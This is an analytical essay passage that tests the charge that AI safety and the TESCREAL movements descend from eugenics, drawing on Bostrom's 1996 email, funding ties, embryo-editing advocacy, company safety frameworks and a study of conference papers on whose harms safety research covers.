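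As with population control, claims about people, doctrine and practice each need their own evidence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, conflates some of them. It says that the thinking behind AGI is rooted in eugenics and that racism, classism and ableism are widespread in the AGI movement "as a result". But these prejudices are common in many places with no connection to Francis Galton, so finding them among AI researchers does not show where they came from.

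### People and money

The British biologist Julian Huxley connects transhumanism to the old eugenics. In 1957 he wrote that humanity could transcend itself, and he called this belief transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, notes that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. C. P. Blacker of IPPF was a leading figure in the same society, so transhumanism and international family planning share roots in British eugenics.

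The connection is weaker after Huxley. Frederick Osborn had personally led both the American Eugenics Society and the Population Council, whereas the Extropians organised more than a decade after Huxley's death and share mostly a word and an ambition with him. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

The connections are much better documented from the 1990s on. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. An article he wrote in 2003 became a starting point for longtermism, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that AGI would by default end in disaster. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and backed the AI company DeepMind. Open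 Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud, put $500 million into Anthropic through his companies.

The most damaging evidence about an individual is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a student. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how readers would take the claim. According to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence on the same list, and members worried that the press would call them neo-eugenicists.

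Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive. He apologised, called the slur repulsive and said that the message did not represent his views "then or now". He said he would leave it to people who knew more to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, though he favoured some uses of genetic screening by prospective parents. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Oxford University, which employed him, investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

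He apologised for a specific act, which Planned Parenthood did not at first do over Margaret Sanger. But many readers objected that he had withdrawn the slur more clearly than the claim. Their objection is fair, because someone who no longer believes that a race is less intelligent can say so without being a geneticist.

In 2024 there was a dispute over whom rationalists associate with. In June the *Guardian* reported that Manifest, a prediction-market conference in Berkeley, California, had hosted several speakers with a history of promoting eugenics or racist ideas. They included Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote *Defending eugenics*, and Richard Hanania, who had once written for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym and has since disavowed that work. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, owned the venue.

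Austin Chen, one of the organisers, answered that they had not chosen guests for their views on race. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, disputed parts of the newspaper's account. On effective altruism's online forum, some members defended open debate, while others argued that such guests drove away people the movement needed to hear from. Because the conference was about forecasting, it is weak evidence of what AI safety researchers do at work, but better evidence that some people close to the field do not see support for eugenics as a reason to withhold an invitation.

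### Is transhumanism eugenics?

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a conversation with Gebru, Torres says that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, usually called liberal eugenics. "Liberal" means that individuals and parents, not the state, decide which technologies to use, but Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice.

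This part of the charge has some merit, since Osborn's eugenics also left the choice to couples. *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023), an essay that draws on disability scholarship, objects that transhumanists treat disability as an impairment to remove, when many disabled people value the culture they have built around it. Few people who want to enhance everybody's senses would support a deaf couple who want a deaf child.

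Eugenics in its ordinary sense involves deciding who should have children. A transhumanist who wants better hearing for anyone who asks for it isn't doing that, and neither is an engineer building AGI, since a machine has no heredity. Critics can include the engineer only by stretching the word to cover any attempt to make a superior being. Gebru's example is Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and hoped the technology would lead to beings that surpass humans. His hopes are strange enough to deserve criticism without being called eugenics.

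Some longtermist writing does sort people. In a 2002 article on threats to humanity's future, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children. He thought genetic engineering would make the problem irrelevant before it mattered, but Osborn had expressed the same worry in 1958. In a 2013 dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries do more to shape innovation and the economy. This ranks people by their expected usefulness, as Osborn ranked parents. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and predicts that putting it into practice would worsen global inequality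 and white supremacy.

Effective altruists' spending is evidence against the charge. *A dangerous calculation*, a critical article in New Humanist, says the movement strongly promotes mosquito nets and malaria tablets in Africa because they save lives so cheaply. A eugenicist who wanted fewer poor Africans would be unlikely to fund them. Beckstead's argument applies only when other things are equal, which they almost never are, so it has not redirected this money to hospitals in Switzerland.

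### Objections to the bundle

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan thinks the label is useful for showing outsiders what opponents in Silicon Valley have in common. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. But both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats assume that citizens should vote.

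Brennan objects that Torres turns assumptions behind a debate into beliefs that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist can accept that AI is dangerous while rejecting transhumanism. *Against TESCREALISM* goes further, arguing that anyone can discredit any idea by grouping it arbitrarily with bad ones, as people do when they attack moderate Muslims by pointing to terrorists.

That is too hasty, because the set is not arbitrary, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky do belong to several of the movements. But shared leaders do not show what the members want. Gebru and Torres partly accept this, saying that some people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to these ideas.

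Brennan also argues that the quarrel is largely about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they think about posthumans. If that is right, evidence about what AI systems can do might settle the matter, but the history of eugenics cannot.

### What people in the field have done

There is less evidence of eugenic practice than of eugenic talk. Globaia quotes Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that took points away from candidates with an IQ of 100 and gave points only to those above 120. Such a system would sort people by measured intelligence for jobs and influence, though not for parenthood.

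The closest case to eugenics itself is the Berkeley Genomics Project, a small effort founded in late 2024 to argue for editing the genes of human embryos. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) profiles its founder, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI trying to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity and concluded that nobody alive was clever enough. He hopes that some of the children born from edited embryos would solve the problem. He puts the chance that AGI turns on humanity by 2050 at about 20 per cent, which he thinks leaves time for the children to grow up.

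Here AI safety is the stated reason for altering heredity, so the charge fits. Parents would choose, as Osborn wanted, and the aim, like his, is to benefit society and not just the child. Mother Jones reports that the idea attracts some of the billionaires who paid for the AI boom. One former employee's project does not show what AI safety organisations in general are working towards, but the connection is not only historical.

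Work done in the name of safety has also hurt people in ways unrelated to heredity. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour reading descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train filters to keep such material out of its products. Some said the work left them "mentally scarred". Their complaint is against their employer and OpenAI, and does not depend on Bostrom's email.

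### The charge in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) attributes the attention Coxon received to what looked like a coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks". After the American elections in November, Torres reported in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* on plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute", which Torres hopes will influence young progressives entering Congress.

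Maréchal (2026) brings a related argument to policymakers in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asking why the economy and democracy should depend on "cult-like beliefs" about AGI.

The political right has its own version of the charge. *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a London student newspaper (Mathur, 2026), reports that an account linked to the Pentagon declared on 16 September that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* attacks the movement for neglecting family, God and country. It says that the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruists, comes close to eugenics because he denies newborn babies the same claim to life as self-aware people. Torres also cites Singer's defence of infanticide in some cases of disability.

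Family planning has been in this position for decades, with C-Fam and feminist scholars making similar criticisms for opposite purposes. A reply that satisfies one side is unlikely to satisfy the other. If effective altruists gave more money to research on racial bias, that might please Torres but probably not Dossier. When the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words in 2023, it did not address either side's argument about the movement's aims.

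### Two records under the five tests

Gebru and Torres compare AI safety with eugenics, not population control. Comparing the records of AI safety and population control can still help show what reform would look like in each, but it can't show that AI safety descends from population control or will repeat its abuses.

The largest difference is in the treatment of clients. Population programmes carried out procedures on people whom investigators could later find, as in Peru and Greenland. AI safety has no clients in this sense, and nobody has produced a list of people injured by its alleged eugenics. The charge is about ideas, associations and priorities. There is therefore no one to compensate through a scheme like Denmark's, and little to redress beyond what Bostrom owes the people he insulted and what companies owe their workers.

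The other tests therefore matter more. The test of a population organisation's stated aim was whether it would be content if fertility stayed the same. An AI safety organisation could similarly say whether it would be content if AI never became dangerous and people went on living ordinary human lives for as long as the Earth lasts. Most people who fear extinction would be delighted. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is broader than extinction and includes permanently falling short of humanity's potential, so on his view that future could count as a catastrophe. A donor who shares his view is paying for something many supporters of AI safety have not agreed to.

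The rules that bind staff are mostly the companies' own. Leading developers publish frameworks that list which dangerous abilities in a model should trigger extra safeguards. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, points out that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for racial discrimination. Two exceptions are Nvidia, which refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

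Funding for AI safety is concentrated, as it was in the early population movement. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife have given over $1 billion through Open Philanthropy, according to New Humanist, though not all of it for AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's public offering to bring effective altruism billions more.

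This would also tie the field's funding to the success of a company the field is supposed to watch. Many in IPPF had a similar worry about population money. Even an honest researcher whose funding depends on Anthropic's shareholders might hesitate to recommend that Anthropic stop.

### Alliances for different reasons

Supporters of AI safety have made broader and looser alliances than the one at Cairo. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Safety groups, children's advocates, civil rights groups and many Republican state officials opposed the measure, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination was among those at risk, so people who study bias and people who fear extinction shared an interest in defeating the ban.

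On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The introduction listed several concerns, including lost jobs, lost freedom, national security and extinction, so the signatories could support the ban for different reasons.

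Bannon's broadcasts have attacked transhumanism for years, but he signed a statement from an institute that Gebru and Torres place among the transhumanists' heirs. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research. Agreement on a policy is therefore poor evidence of shared doctrine, whether critics or supporters of AI safety cite it.

Coxon's resignation produced a similar mixture in 2026. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile account from the right by DataRepublican, says that prominent Democrats, heads of AI companies and safety campaigners all quoted his post. It treats this as a sign of a campaign and traces the organisations' money to effective altruists. The funding links deserve scrutiny, but a senator may repeat a warning simply because she finds it alarming. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*,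 which criticises the movement from the left, observes that effective altruists overlap with the right-wing technologists now fighting them over AI policy.

The Cairo allies did not have to settle what to do about women who wanted many children. The signatories of the 2025 statement have postponed a similar question, whether anyone should build superintelligence once it is safe. Bostrom argues in his book that a machine with the right values would be worth building. Someone who signed to protect human dignity might want it never built. The statement makes public support a condition for building it, which leaves the question open. The alliance could break up if scientists ever announced that they had met the other condition, safety.

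### Whose harms, whose decisions, which policies

Evidence of substantive change in a family planning programme would be how it treats a woman who refuses what it offers. In AI safety, the evidence would have to be whose harms researchers study, who decides what to fund, and which policies the field asks for.

Silva and Oduro offer the best measurement of the first of these. They used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers, overtaking research on AI ethics. Eleven per cent of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

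Part of this gap comes from the method. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. A paper about racist chatbots would normally go under ethics even if its authors considered it safety work. Race was also rare outside safety research. Only 254 papers in the whole collection, about 0.4 per cent, focused on it. Only three of those 254 described racial harm in the language of safety, a result that depends less on how the categories were defined. Silva and Oduro attribute the neglect to the field's intellectual roots, but their counts would be the same if safety researchers left discrimination to colleagues who already studied it.

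Leaving present harms to colleagues is defensible as long as those colleagues also have money and influence. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Black people too, so work to prevent one doesn't serve only white people. The complaint is stronger when leaders of the field treat present harms as a distraction. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They matter now to people such as a man wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error.

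Funding decisions are harder to study from outside. Useful evidence would include how many grants go to people who disagree with the donors, and whether anyone outside a small circle in California and Oxford can start or stop a grant. AI safety funders could publish their reasons for making or refusing large grants now, rather than leaving this to historians as the Population Council did.

Policies are easier to check. An organisation that supports a law requiring companies to test for catastrophic misuse could also support tests for discrimination in hiring or medical care, and its lobbying records would show whether it did. If it gave up the discrimination tests to get the misuse tests, critics would have good evidence about its priorities, though not about its views on heredity. Support for embryo editing as an answer to AI risk would be different, because that policy is about which children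 people should have. An organisation that wants to distance itself from eugenics could say whether it funds work on embryo editing.
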